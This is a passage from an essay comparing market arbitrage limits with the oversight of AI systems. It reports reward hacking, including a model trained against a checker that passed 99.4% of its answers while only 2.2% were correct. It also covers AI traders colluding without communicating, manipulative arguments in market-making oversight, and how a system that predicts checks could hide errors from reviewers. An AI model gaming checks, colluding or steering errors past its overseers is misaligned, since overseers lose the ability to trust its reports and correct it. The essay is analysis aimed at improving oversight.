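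These results are hard to reconcile with a large role for arbitrage, but they don't rule one out. If traders moved into every strategy to a similar extent, arbitrage could lower all the returns without explaining why some fell more than others.

In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) raise more doubt about the effect of publication. They had a computer generate about 29,000 ratios from company accounts, with no theory about which should matter. For each of about 200 published predictors, they selected the ratios whose returns were more than two standard errors from zero in the years its original study covered, a test that about one worthless ratio in 20 would pass by luck. In later years, the published predictors kept 53% of their original return and the selected ratios kept 51%.

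If journal articles had caused most of the decay, unpublished patterns should have lasted better. One possible reason they didn't is that the published and unpublished patterns overlap. In the computer search, data up to 1980 were enough to show that companies which invested heavily or issued many shares tended to do badly afterwards, and researchers published some of the same ideas decades later. Traders who read about one version of a pattern may have removed others too, or traders may have found the patterns by running similar searches. In either case, informed trading could still have lowered the returns, but McLean and Pontiff's 32 percentage points would be a poor measure of publication's effect.

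Returns in this study also depended on the period. The strongest themes that the computer found in data up to 1980 earned as much on average from 1981 to 2004 as they had before, but only about 40% as much after 2004. Luck can't easily explain a pattern that holds up for 24 years in new data and then weakens. The spread of the internet, cheaper trading and the growth of published research fit that history better.

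Falck and colleagues tested their American strategies on data the original authors had not used, from markets including Japan, Britain, Australia and South Korea. Sharpe ratios fell by about 90% before adjustment, but by 25% to 50% after adjusting for the smaller number of shares in foreign markets. With fewer shares, a strategy can't spread its risk as widely. In the simplest version of the adjustment, the Sharpe ratio grows with the square root of the number of shares, so an equally good strategy would score only a third as high with 500 shares as with 4,500.

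Most of these patterns were therefore not accidents of American data. But the foreign results can't separate luck from arbitrage, because the records begin between 1996 and 2007, when some of the strategies were already published. Differences in accounting rules could also weaken a real pattern abroad.

### What is left after trading costs

The returns so far leave out trading costs. A buyer usually pays slightly more for a share than a seller would get at the same moment, and a trader who replaces their shares every month pays that difference each time. In *A Taxonomy of Anomalies and Their Trading Costs*, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2016) found that most anomaly strategies that replaced less than half of their holdings each month still made money after trading costs if traders took care to limit those costs, but few strategies that replaced more did.

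One of the most effective precautions was to set a stricter standard for buying a share than for keeping it. For example, a trader might buy only shares in the top tenth of a ranking but hold them until they fall out of the top fifth. This avoids paying to sell a share that has slipped a few places and may soon move back up.

Chen and Velikov, in *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, found that 204 anomalies earned an average of about 0.04% a month, or roughly 50 cents a year on $100, after allowing for trading costs, decay after publication and the lower returns since the early 2000s. Several ways of combining anomalies earned around 0.5% a month, not counting the effect of a large trader's own orders on the price.

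Small companies help explain how so much could disappear. McLean and Pontiff gave nearly all their portfolios equal weights, so a tiny company counted as much as a giant one. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann tried both equal weights and weights that favoured larger companies. They ranked their ratios by average return over the previous 30 years and followed the lowest fifth, which a trader would bet against. With equal weights, the average monthly loss fell from 0.59% over those 30 years to 0.49% in the next year. When larger companies counted for more, it fell from 0.38% to 0.16%. The pattern persisted most in the shares that cost the most to trade.

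Brav, Heaton and Li (2010), in *The Limits of the Limits of Arbitrage*, questioned whether risk to arbitrageurs explains this. If it does, errors should be larger among volatile shares whether the price is too high or too low, since a trader can lose money on either kind of bet. They found this pattern among shares that seemed overpriced, such as those of fast-growing companies with poor later returns, but found no support for it among shares that seemed underpriced.

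Costs that apply only to short selling would produce this lopsided result, as they did with Palm. Chu, Hirshleifer and Ma (2020), in *The Causal Effect of Limits to Arbitrage on Asset Pricing Anomalies*, studied a trial in which American regulators relaxed short-selling rules for a group of shares chosen almost at random. Eleven well-known anomalies became weaker among those shares during the trial. Because the choice was nearly random, the shares were unlikely to differ in some other way that would explain the change.

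Together, these two studies support short-selling costs more strongly than volatility as the reason errors last. They don't explain why some shares stay too cheap, since a trader can buy those without selling anything short. Part of the reason may be that nobody can be sure which shares are too cheap.

### Errors too faint to find

*The Statistical Limit of Arbitrage* (Da, Nagel and Xiu, 2024) studies traders who pay no trading costs but have to learn from past returns which shares are mispriced. It measures a mispricing by the share's alpha, which is its average return beyond what it should earn for its exposure to common risks. Alpha is positive for an underpriced share and negative for an overpriced one.

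Inquire Europe's *IN CASE YOU MISSED IT* (2025) reports that Xiu, in a talk to investors, compared the difficulty to picking up coins scattered on the ground. Some are real and some are fake, and picking up a fake one costs money. There are too many to examine each one properly, so even the best collector will pick up some fakes.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 shares are mispriced, half too high and half too low, and that a bet in the right direction on any one of them has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.44. If the bets are uncorrelated, a trader who knows all 100 can spread money across them and reach a Sharpe ratio ten times as high, or 4.4. Another trader has only five years of returns and flags every share whose average return is more than two standard errors from zero. This trader will flag about 16 of the 100 mispriced shares and about 41 of the 900 correctly priced ones. Nearly three quarters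 of the flags are therefore wrong, even though the false-alarm rate is under 5%.

The trader can do better by betting a little on every share, in proportion to its past average return. In a simple version of Da and colleagues' model, where all shares are equally volatile and have no risks in common, the resulting Sharpe ratio is approximately:

S = S*² / √(S*² + N/T)

Here S* is the Sharpe ratio with full knowledge, N is the number of shares and T is the number of years of data. With S* = 4.4, N = 1,000 and T = 5, S is about 1.3. Raising S to 2.2, half of S*, would take about 17 years of data, and the same shares would have to stay mispriced by the same amount throughout.

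The term N/T represents the mistakes in the trader's estimates. Each extra share adds another alpha to estimate, so watching more shares helps only if enough of them are mispriced.

Da and colleagues prove that no method of learning from past returns can avoid this problem entirely. The best strategy uses the best possible estimate of each alpha, given the data. That estimate is usually closer to zero than the past average, because it allows for the shares with the highest past returns probably having been lucky as well as underpriced. Da and colleagues also construct a strategy that comes as close as possible to the limit when there are many shares and enough data, so a cleverer algorithm could not do much better with the same information.

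How much the limit matters depends on how large and how common the errors are. A trader can pick out a few very large alphas, and when almost all shares have weak alphas, betting a little on each share is close to the best possible strategy. The gap between what a trader can earn and what they could earn with full knowledge is widest when alphas are both rare and weak, which Da and colleagues found to be the usual case in American shares. Among 12,734 shares with at least five years of data between 1965 and 2020, only 7.6% had estimated alphas more than two standard errors from zero, compared with the roughly 4.6% expected from luck alone.

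They then tested four strategies on this market from 1970 to 2020, choosing shares each month using the previous five years of data. The best had an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.82. They estimate that a trader who knew the true alphas would have averaged 4.81, almost six times as much. With their figures, including about 2,800 shares and five years of data, the formula above gives a Sharpe ratio of about 0.95. Betting in proportion to past returns actually achieved 0.70, so the simple model describes the real market fairly well.

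A standard method for avoiding false discoveries did slightly worse, at 0.65. It was so strict that it held no shares in 284 of the 612 months, and only about six on average in the others. The best strategy held thousands, most of them without enough evidence to show that they were mispriced. In this market, a trader could profit from many errors together without being able to identify any particular one with confidence.

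### How firm is the limit?

A trader who looks only at a share's past returns ignores a lot of information, such as the company's profits and debts. Da and colleagues therefore repeated the test with portfolios that grouped shares by more than 200 characteristics, including industry. The best strategy now reached 1.71, but most of the apparent gain from using more information was due to hindsight, because many of the characteristics came from research that did not exist at the time. When the trader could use each characteristic only from the year after its publication, the same strategy reached 0.61, while the estimate for full knowledge still ranged from 5 to 20.

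The exact figures depend on the method. Chicago Booth Review's *Is There a Ceiling for Gains in Machine-Learned Arbitrage?* (2023) describes an earlier version of the research, which put the two Sharpe ratios at 0.5 and 3. Both were lower than in the later version, but the second was again about six times the first. Nobody can test the higher figure by trading, because it assumes a trader who knows every alpha. Da and colleagues can estimate total mispricing only because the errors in thousands of separate estimates largely average out.

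The lower figure leaves out trading costs, and Inquire Europe notes that including them might eliminate the profit. Most of the gains came between the late 1980s and the early 2000s. After about 2005, the strategies based on individual shares earned little additional profit. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann found a similar weakening in their accounting ratios after 2004.

The limit applies to traders who have to learn from a record of monthly returns. It does not cover strategies that trade within days, where there is far more data, or traders with a different kind of evidence. The geologist's report on the oil well, for example, would reveal an error that no study of past prices could find. Anyone could see that Palm and 3Com were wrongly priced from just the two share prices and the terms of the distribution, without using statistics.

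## What carries over from markets to the oversight of AI

Most of the evidence from markets concerns informed traders who fail to remove the errors of less informed ones. In the noise trader model, for example, the arbitrageurs know exactly what an asset is worth, while the traders who push its price the wrong way do not. The overseer of a stronger AI model is the less informed party, so this evidence does not by itself show that weaker overseers can find errors in stronger systems.

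Share prices predict better than nearly anyone who trades on them, yet the prices of Palm and 3Com were plainly inconsistent. Such a process can therefore contain errors that an ordinary person can see, if nobody gains by correcting them. This narrower conclusion carries over to AI systems, whose visible errors should persist where training does not penalize them.

### Errors that nobody gains by correcting

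Companies often keep making a mistake for years after many investors have noticed it. Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's entry on efficiency that this happens because the investors can't profit from correcting it. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion under its present chief executive and would be worth $11 billion under a better one. If everyone expects the chief executive to stay, $10 billion is the right price and trading the shares earns nothing. An investor could buy 1% of the company and campaign for a change, but would pay for the whole campaign and receive only 1% of the gain, or $10 million. Investors with larger stakes sometimes run such campaigns, so the mistakes most likely to last are those that cost more to correct than any one investor would gain.

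In AI, training rewards can have the same effect as profits. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models make up facts because training and tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Deducting a quarter of a point for each wrong answer would reduce that average to zero. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the best-known tests in some such way, because adding a separate test for made-up facts would leave the reward for guessing in place.

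Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins more often in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the habit grew over several generations of models until it was hard to miss. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the cause was a reward meant for good answers in a "Nerdy" style that also favoured metaphors about creatures. That style accounted for only 2.5% of responses but two thirds of the goblin mentions, and further training spread the habit to other styles. OpenAI then removed the reward. Users needed no expertise to notice the goblins, but the habit did little harm, and a developer would probably have looked for the cause of a damaging error sooner.

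In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) deliberately produced a much worse failure. They trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, using an automatic checker that looked only at the last two digits of each answer. Each question came with a hint that had the last two digits right and earlier ones wrong, so a model that copied the hint would pass. After 20 rounds of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Anyone who compared a whole answer with the rules could have seen the mistake.

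Before those 20 rounds, the researchers had shown the model many examples of wrong answers that would pass, so the experiment does not measure how often this happens in practice. In their simpler simulations, the result depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. When 10% were wrong, training made the system more accurate. When 30% were wrong, accuracy rose and then fell, and when half were wrong, it fell throughout.

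*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a similar fault in programming, where some sets of tests accept programs that don't work. It finds that the models already wrote these faulty programs before training began, so the researchers could sample programs from an untrained model and predict fairly well which tests would later reward errors.

### Matching the parts

| In markets | In the oversight of AI |
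|---|---|
| The price of an asset | A model's output |
| Arbitrageurs' capital | The budget for review |
| Investors who judge a fund by past returns | Overseers who judge a model by its record |
| Publication of an anomaly | Training a model against a reported fault |

An AI's wrong answer can be easier to correct than a wrong market price. An arbitrageur who sells an overpriced share lowers its price only slightly, and needs a great deal of money to outweigh all the buyers. An overseer with the authority to reject an answer can remove it completely, whatever anyone else thinks of it.

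Capital and review budgets both limit how many errors people can act on, but they tend to run short at different times. Shleifer and Vishny's arbitrageurs have the least money when prices are most wrong, because they have just made losses. A company whose AI model has just made an expensive mistake will probably spend more on review. Its review budget is at greater risk when reviewers find nothing. Suppose one output in 1,000 is wrong on average, and a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs every three months. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of errors will find none in about 45% of those periods, and a careless one who catches 20% will find none in about 82%. A manager who sees an empty report can't tell whether the model is excellent, the reviewer is careless or no error happened to come up.

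Overseers who judge a model by its record may stop checking too soon after a run of good answers, much as investors who judge a fund by its returns may leave too soon after a loss. The record may also reflect memory instead of skill. Sury's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* describes research on language models that trade shares. The models sometimes returned thousands of percent on historical data because they had memorized it, but even the best lost half their performance or more on data from after their training ended.

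A good record also has to be long. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, an overseer who checks 500 answers will find no errors about 60% of the time, even if every check is perfect. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, proves a related limit for calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. To detect a mismatch as large as the model's error rate, an overseer needs at least roughly 1/(error rate) answers whose correctness is known. If the error rate falls to a tenth of what it was, the test therefore needs about ten times as many answers.

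Traders who read about an anomaly appear to reduce its return, but this takes years and depends on many of them acting separately. A developer who can trace a fault to its cause can remove the cause at once, as OpenAI did with the goblin reward. Correcting a sample may also be enough. Moya and colleagues checked the full answer in a random quarter of the cases their checker accepted, and adjusted the training to discourage the errors they found. The model's final answers were then correct 95.2% of the time, and checking every accepted answer raised this only to 97.2%. Faults can also be concentrated in a few places. In the programming study, 18 sets of tests accounted for about half of the wrongly rewarded programs.

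### When a check pays

Checking an output pays for itself if

e × c × L > k

where e is the error rate, c is the catch rate, L is the loss avoided by catching an error and k is the cost of a check. If a check costs $5, catches half of all errors and saves $1,000 each time it catches one, it pays only when more than 1% of outputs are wrong. At an error rate of 2%, each check saves $10 on average. At 0.5%, it saves $2.50.

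Suppose a company uses a million outputs a year and 0.5% are wrong. These 5,000 errors cost it $5 million. Its reviewers could easily spot half of them, which would save $2.5 million, but checking every output would cost $5 million. The company therefore loses less money by accepting the errors.

This is close to Grossman and Stiglitz's argument that prices can't reflect all information that is costly to gather. If review and retraining removed every error, the company would have no financial reason to keep reviewing. It would stop, and new errors would build up until review was worthwhile again. Cheaper checks lower the error rate at which review becomes worthwhile. At $2.50 a check, that rate would be 0.5%.

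The rule also predicts that the visible errors that last longest should mostly be cheap ones. If an error costs $1 million instead of $1,000, checking pays even when only one output in 100,000 is wrong. But a company may count only the losses it bears itself. If customers bear $800 of each $1,000 loss, review stops paying for the company when the error rate falls below 5%, instead of 1%. Like the investor with a small stake, the company would pay the full cost of a correction and receive only part of the benefit.

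An average error rate can make review look less worthwhile than it is. If a tenth of the million outputs contain half of the 5,000 errors, the error rate among them is 2.5%, and each $5 check there saves $12.50 on average. The company would gain by checking only those outputs.

For a second check, c should include only the errors that the first one missed. Suppose the first checker catches 60 of 100 errors. Running it again might catch only two more, because it tends to miss the same ones. A different checker that catches only 30% of errors, but whose misses are unrelated to the first checker's, would catch 12 of the remaining 40. *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) also makes the point that a less accurate check can be the better one to add.

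Finding some errors is worth far more than $1,000. If a check exposes a fault that would have recurred in 200 outputs, and the developer can remove it, the check saves $200,000. Review then pays for itself even if only one output in 20,000 has such a fault. An overseer loses nothing by reporting a fault, and the report is worth more the more widely people use it, whereas a trader who told everyone about a mispricing would lose the profit as others traded on it.

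### How overseers differ from traders

Overseers don't need to make a profit. A hospital can check every dose that an AI model recommends, even if the checks cost more than the mistakes would, and a regulator can require this. The rule above predicts what a company will do if it considers only its costs. A wrong share price may persist because nobody is in a position to correct it, but someone could usually pay for more review of an AI model.

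Overseers can also repeat the event that produced an error. Nobody can rerun Palm's first day of trading to see whether its price was an accident, but an overseer can ask a model the same medical question 20 times, or change the patient's name and ask again. Contradictory answers would expose an error, but agreement is weaker evidence, since a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it every time. Wang proves that in the worst case, no amount of such testing can establish how well calibrated a model is unless somebody knows the right answers. Still, in Wang's data, answers that models gave with more confidence were more often right, although a model's confidence did not reliably show how miscalibrated it was.

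Traders usually find out eventually whether they were right, as those who bet against Palm did when 3Com distributed its Palm shares, but an overseer may never learn whether a piece of legal advice was sound. Collecting more of the same evidence may not help. Moya and colleagues prove that a complete record of training, including every question, answer, verdict and internal setting of the model, can be identical whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong. Someone has to use another method to find out whether at least some answers are right, as the researchers did by checking the whole sequence of digits.

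Finally, a model's errors may depend on what its overseers check, whereas noise traders don't choose their mistakes to avoid arbitrageurs. In the digit experiment, training pushed the errors into the part of the answer that the checker ignored, without the model having to intend it. A more capable model might do this deliberately. If reviewers always read only the first page of a ten-page report, they will miss every error on the other nine pages, however well they did in a test with errors on page one. If they read one page at random, they have a 10% chance of seeing any given error, wherever it is. The rule for when a check is worthwhile is therefore only as reliable as the catch rate it uses, and a system that can predict the checks can lower that rate.

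### Human traders against AI traders

*The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026), presented at a conference of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, gives a mathematical model of a market in which people and AI programs repeatedly trade one asset. Each person gets a private hint about the asset's value, for example from talking to a company's suppliers. The programs get no hints and learn from their profits how much to buy or sell at each price. They end up trading exactly like a perfectly rational investor who knows only the price.

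People who reason perfectly always earn more than the programs, because they have their own hints and can also learn from the price. Dou and colleagues then consider people who use their own hints correctly but ignore what the price reveals about everyone else's. These people often earn more than the programs even though they reason less well.

The programs earn more than people who ignore the price only when there is little noise trading and the hints are of middling quality. If the hints are very accurate, a person who has one knows more than can be learned from the price. If they are very poor, little information gets into the price for the programs to learn. In the paper's main numerical example, the standard deviation of the asset's value is 1. Once the standard deviation of noise traders' demand exceeds 0.3, people who ignore the price earn more than the programs, whatever the quality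 of their hints.

The programs all learn the same strategy, so they buy and sell together and move the price against themselves. As their number grows, each program's profit falls towards zero.

Here a weaker reasoner beats a stronger one, but only with information that the stronger one lacks, like the secretly seeded clouds in Elga's example. Dou and colleagues build that advantage into the model to study its effects. The advantage might disappear if a program could read the suppliers' emails. Their result gives overseers a reason to value what they know and the system doesn't, such as what a customer said on the phone. It does not show that an overseer with the same information as a stronger system could find that system's errors.

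AI traders that have private information may also fail to correct prices. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2023), such traders learned to keep their profits above the competitive level without agreeing or communicating, which made the market less efficient. A company that uses several AI reviewers should not assume that competition among them will expose every error.

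### A market in arguments

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes using a kind of market as a method of oversight. Two AI models and a person consider a question such as "Is this bridge safe?" One model, the forecaster, predicts how likely the person will be to answer yes at the end. The other, the trader, gives the argument that will move the person's opinion furthest from that prediction. The forecaster takes the argument into account and predicts again, and the process repeats until the predictions stop changing. Developers then discard the trader and keep the forecaster, which should now be able to predict immediately what a person would conclude after hearing all the arguments.

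Hubinger compares the forecaster's prediction to a market price. If a trader could find an argument that changed the person's mind, the trader would gain by presenting it, so a stable prediction suggests that no such argument is left. But unlike an ordinary prediction market, which pays out according to what happens, this one pays out according to what the person believes, even if that belief is false. Hubinger accepts that if false arguments are more convincing than true ones, the forecaster may learn to give the wrong answer.

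The trader must also be short-sighted. Suppose the person thinks there is a 50% chance that the bridge is safe, and one decisive argument would raise this to 90%. Presenting that argument right away would move the person by 40 points. A trader that planned ahead could first use a misleading argument to lower the figure to 20%, then present the decisive one, moving the person by 100 points in total. Hubinger therefore wants developers to train the trader to optimize only for the effect of its next argument, and to verify that it does.

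In the comments, AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that this method can settle fewer questions than debate. In a debate about the total of 1,024 numbers, the judge can follow a single disputed subtotal down to one number. In Hubinger's market, a person who can add only two numbers at a time has no reason to trust the trader's subtotals, so they have to go through the whole list. Hubinger replied that the trader could cite the forecaster's answers for shorter lists, which the person could trust because the forecaster would learn to answer the simplest questions correctly first.

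Shah answered that outside arithmetic it is often unclear which questions are simpler, so mistakes could support each other. A forecaster that believes 2 + 5 = 8 can use this to justify 8 − 5 = 2, and vice versa. He also doubted that the predictions would always settle. If the trader can find an objection to every answer, including the true one, the person's opinion may never stop changing.

Experiments have not yet tested the method's main promise. Holmes (2024), in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, built a small version without the training steps. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran up to ten rounds with existing language models and compared each model's last answer with its first. Over five sets of questions, average accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points for the Qwen models. The change ranged from −1 to about +3 points for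 the GPT models and from −1 to +5 points for the Llama models. Part of the gain may have come from giving the models another chance to think. The same model played both roles, so there was no capability gap, and no person took part. Gho and colleagues also assumed that the model argued in good faith.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, extend the idea from forecasts to other decisions. They point out that an AI system rewarded as soon as its information changes someone's mind can gain by leaving out other information. Suppose a person thinks an event has a 10% chance, and the system knows one fact that would raise this to 40% and another that would then lower it to 20%. The system earns more by mentioning only the first. They propose letting other copies of the system add what is missing, and having the person reward each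 contribution only after considering everything said.

This encourages corrections, but only if they are worth their cost. In one of their examples, the right decision is worth 1 more than the wrong one. If a system recommends the right decision, another copy can counter with a misleading objection at little cost, and answering the objection would cost 100. The system therefore never recommends the right decision, and the person makes the wrong one even though every copy of the system knows which is right.

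## Whether some errors are invisible to any weaker tester

The argument that a much stronger system leaves no predictable errors has mathematical counterparts. Researchers have proved that a computer can set probabilities that no trader in a large class can keep profiting from forever. Others have proved that someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass any weather forecasting test that has an end date and reliably passes true experts. How far these results apply to an overseer depends on how much data the overseer has, whether they learn the right answers, and whether they can consult a rival expert.

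### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

A person can have all the information needed to work out whether a distant digit of π is a 7 and still be unsure, because the calculation takes time. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) studied how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements like this before anyone has proved or disproved them. They treat each probability as a price. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a system that gives the statement a 70% probability has to buy or sell shares in it at 70 cents. Meanwhile, a slow but reliable process, such as a program that lists proofs, reveals more and more true statements.

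A trader is a rule for how many shares to buy or sell each day, given the prices so far. It is efficient if the time needed to compute its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. On any day, what the process has revealed may be consistent with many different values for the trader's shares. The trader exploits the market if the lowest of these values never falls below some fixed loss, while the highest grows without limit.

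Suppose the system always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the process lists a proof of it on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day exploits the market, because the trader risks at most $5 before the proof appears and gains 50 cents a day forever afterwards.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can always set prices that no efficient trader exploits. Their method starts with a single trader, whose orders must change smoothly as prices change. If the trader buys at 40 cents and sells at 60, it must do neither at some price in between, and it can't make money at that price. A standard theorem extends this to many statements at once. The computer finds such prices only approximately, but closely enough that the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, or less than $1 in total.

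The computer goes through a list of all the efficient traders, adding one a day to a combined fund. It gives each trader a budget and scales down any trade that could lose more than that budget allows. Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a trader needs, so the fund includes a copy of each trader with $1, another with $2, and so on. Trader number k with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, which limits the fund's total possible loss to $2. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the fund could too, because it copies a fixed fraction of that trader's orders. So the computer only has to set prices that the fund can't exploit.

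Such prices can still be wrong. If distant digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the system will learn to price "the nth digit is a 7" at about 10 cents, although each share is worth either $1 or nothing. As with Yudkowsky's hydrogen atoms, the price is certain to be wrong, but no efficient trader can tell whether it is too high or too low.

### Errors that come before the limit

In this theorem, exploiting a market means making unlimited profits, so the guarantee allows any finite number of errors. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that prices that meet their standard still meet it if someone changes them on finitely many days. The system could price "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents for the first billion days, and a trader could make about $500 million from this. An overseer could therefore find errors every day of a career without contradicting the theorem.

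There is no general way to work out when the errors will end. Suppose a program could take any provable statement and any price below $1, and give a date after which the statement would always cost more than that price. People could then decide whether any given statement was provable by checking whether it ever cost no more than one of these prices after the corresponding date. No program can decide this for every statement, for much the same reason that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

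The system that sets the prices also needs more computing power than the traders. For each day n, there is a statement "The price of this statement on day n is below 50 cents." A trader who could calculate the price in advance would buy if it was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, gaining at least 50 cents either way. By waiting for each bet to settle before making the next, the trader could repeat this forever and never risk more than $1. So if no efficient trader can exploit the prices, no efficient trader can calculate them all in advance. The method in *Logical Induction* searches for suitable prices by brute force, and Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend it for practical use.

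These traders are better placed than most overseers because they see every price, never run out of time, and eventually learn the truth of every statement the process can settle. The theorem shows that a system could be efficient relative to all such observers in the long run. An AI model trained on a finite set of questions has no such guarantee, because nobody has tested its answers against every efficient critic.

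### Forecasting rain without knowing anything

To introduce the problem of judging forecasts, Foster and Vohra (2011) ask in *Calibration* whether a forecast of a 25% chance of rain was wrong if it rained. One day can't settle this, but a long record might. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 25% of the days for which she says 25%, about 60% of the days for which she says 60%, and so on.

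Being calibrated doesn't make her forecasts useful. In a town where it rains every second day, she could say 50% every day and be perfectly calibrated, even though someone who noticed the pattern could predict each day's weather correctly. She would need to know how often it rains to choose 50%, but in 1998 the same two researchers proved that she can be calibrated without knowing even that. As Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) explain in *A nonmanipulable test*, anyone can use a random device to produce forecasts that will turn out to be calibrated, whatever the weather does.

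The randomness is essential. If the forecaster followed a fixed rule, it could happen to stay dry whenever she gave at least a 50% chance of rain and to rain whenever she gave less, making all her forecasts badly wrong. If she tosses a coin to choose her forecast, the weather can't depend on the result in this way.

One method divides the chance of rain into ten ranges, from 0–10% up to 90–100%. For each range, the forecaster counts how many rainy days there have been above the range's upper limit or below its lower limit. Suppose the days she forecast at 40–50% include three more rainy days than 50% would allow, and the days she forecast at 50–60% include one fewer than 50% would require. She then picks tomorrow's forecast at random, choosing 40–50% with probability 1/4 and 50–60% with probability 3/4.

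Each new forecast moves one of these two tallies by half a day. For example, if she says 40–50% and it rains, the number of rainy days in that range rises by one and the number allowed rises by 0.5, so the excess grows from 3 to 3.5. The sum of the squares of the two tallies is 10 today, and the table gives its value after tomorrow.

| Tomorrow's weather | If she says 40–50% (chance 1/4) | If she says 50–60% (chance 3/4) | Average |
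|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 3.5² + 1² = 13.25 | 3² + 0.5² = 9.25 | 10.25 |
| Dry | 2.5² + 1² = 7.25 | 3² + 1.5² = 11.25 | 10.25 |

The average is the same whether or not it rains, so she doesn't need to know which will happen. She can do something similar every day. If the tally for some range is zero, she uses that range. Otherwise there must be two neighbouring ranges where the lower has had too much rain and the upper too little, because the lowest range can't have had too little and the highest can't have had too much. The sum of squares then grows by at most 1 a day on average. After 10,000 days, the tally for any range will typically be at most about 100 days, or 1% of the total.

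An overseer who keeps a record of a system's forecasts may find a real bias, as with the forecaster Alice, who said 75% when the right figure was 70%. But a system that keeps the same record can adjust its forecasts so that the record shows almost no bias.

### Why a better test does not help

Sandroni proved in 2003 that adding more checks, such as looking at odd and even days separately, is never enough if the test has to end by a fixed date. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) states the theorem as follows. Suppose that, whatever the true probabilities are, a forecaster who knows them passes the test at least 1 − ε of the time. Then there is a random method of forecasting that uses no knowledge of the weather and also passes at least 1 − ε of the time, on every possible sequence of wet and dry days.

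The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and the weather. In a simpler game, you guess which side of a coin your opponent has chosen to show. If you knew how often they chose heads, you could be right at least half the time by always guessing the side they chose more often. You can still be right half the time without knowing this, by tossing your own coin and guessing the side it lands on. John von Neumann's minimax theorem generalizes this result. If you could win with at least a given probability whenever you knew your opponent's odds, some random strategy wins at least that often when you don't know them.

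In the forecasting game, the forecaster wins by passing the test. A forecaster who knew the odds of every weather sequence could report the true probabilities and pass with probability at least 1 − ε. By the minimax theorem, a forecaster who doesn't know the odds also has a randomized strategy that passes with at least that probability.

If a test wrongly fails true experts up to 5% of the time, an ignorant forecaster can guarantee that it fails no more than 5% of the time. The catch rate is then no higher than the false-alarm rate the overseer accepted, so failing the test is no evidence of ignorance. More data doesn't help, because the theorem applies to a million-day test as well as a ten-day one.

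Removing the end date doesn't help either if the overseer sees only the outcomes and the forecasts the forecaster actually made. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) credits this extension to Shmaya's 2008 work.

In all these results, the overseer learns every outcome but has only one forecaster to judge. The overseer also has no prior knowledge of the weather and must be fair to experts in any possible climate. A real meteorologist's forecasts would still be more useful than an uninformed forecaster's, but the overseer cannot reliably tell whether the forecaster is a meteorologist.

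### Using what the theorem leaves out

Some overseers know more than the theorem assumes. Stewart, an economist at the University of Toronto, showed that overseers with prior beliefs about the process can generally test experts if they let true experts fail in cases those beliefs make unlikely. For example, an overseer who is sure that the weather doesn't follow the digits of π need not use a test that is fair to a forecaster who says it does. But if the weather does follow those digits, the overseer will reject the forecaster who correctly says so.

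Another approach is to limit the theories an expert may hold. In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010) consider experts whose theories become precise after enough data, as standard statistical models do. The expert must name a date by which they will have learned enough to predict future frequencies sharply. An expert who knows the process passes this test, and an ignorant one can't be sure of passing. Al-Najjar and colleagues add that no such test is possible if the theory is unrestricted.

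The overseer can also ask what the forecaster would have said if the past had been different. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) describes an earlier proof by Dekel and Feinberg that such questions can expose an ignorant forecaster, provided she gives her whole theory on the first day. Forecasters rarely do this, but an overseer could get similar answers from an AI model by giving saved copies of it different histories. The overseer could not try every history, since even 30 days of wet or dry weather have more than a billion possible histories. Fortnow and Vohra also point out that these tests are impractical, because some have no limit on how long they take and others depend on disputed axioms of set theory.

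### Bringing in a rival expert

A second forecaster can reveal errors that no test of the first alone would find. Suppose a fair coin toss each morning sets that day's chance of rain at either 90% or 10%. The first forecaster doesn't see the coin and says 50% every day. Her forecasts are the best possible without seeing it, and no test of her record alone would show an error. The second forecaster sees the coin and says 90% on some days and 10% on the others. It rains on about 90% of the days when he says 90%, so her 50% was too low on those days. The overseer can find this error by counting how often it rained on those days, without any skill at forecasting.

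Feinberg and Stewart call this approach cross-calibration. They group the days by what both forecasters said and check each forecaster's accuracy within every group. If one puts the chance of a rise in unemployment at 40% whenever the other puts it at 30%, they can't both be right in the long run. Feinberg and Stewart prove that a true expert is certain to pass, whatever the others do. A false expert who is tested with a true one will fail, except in a set of cases that is small in a topological sense, though not necessarily unlikely.

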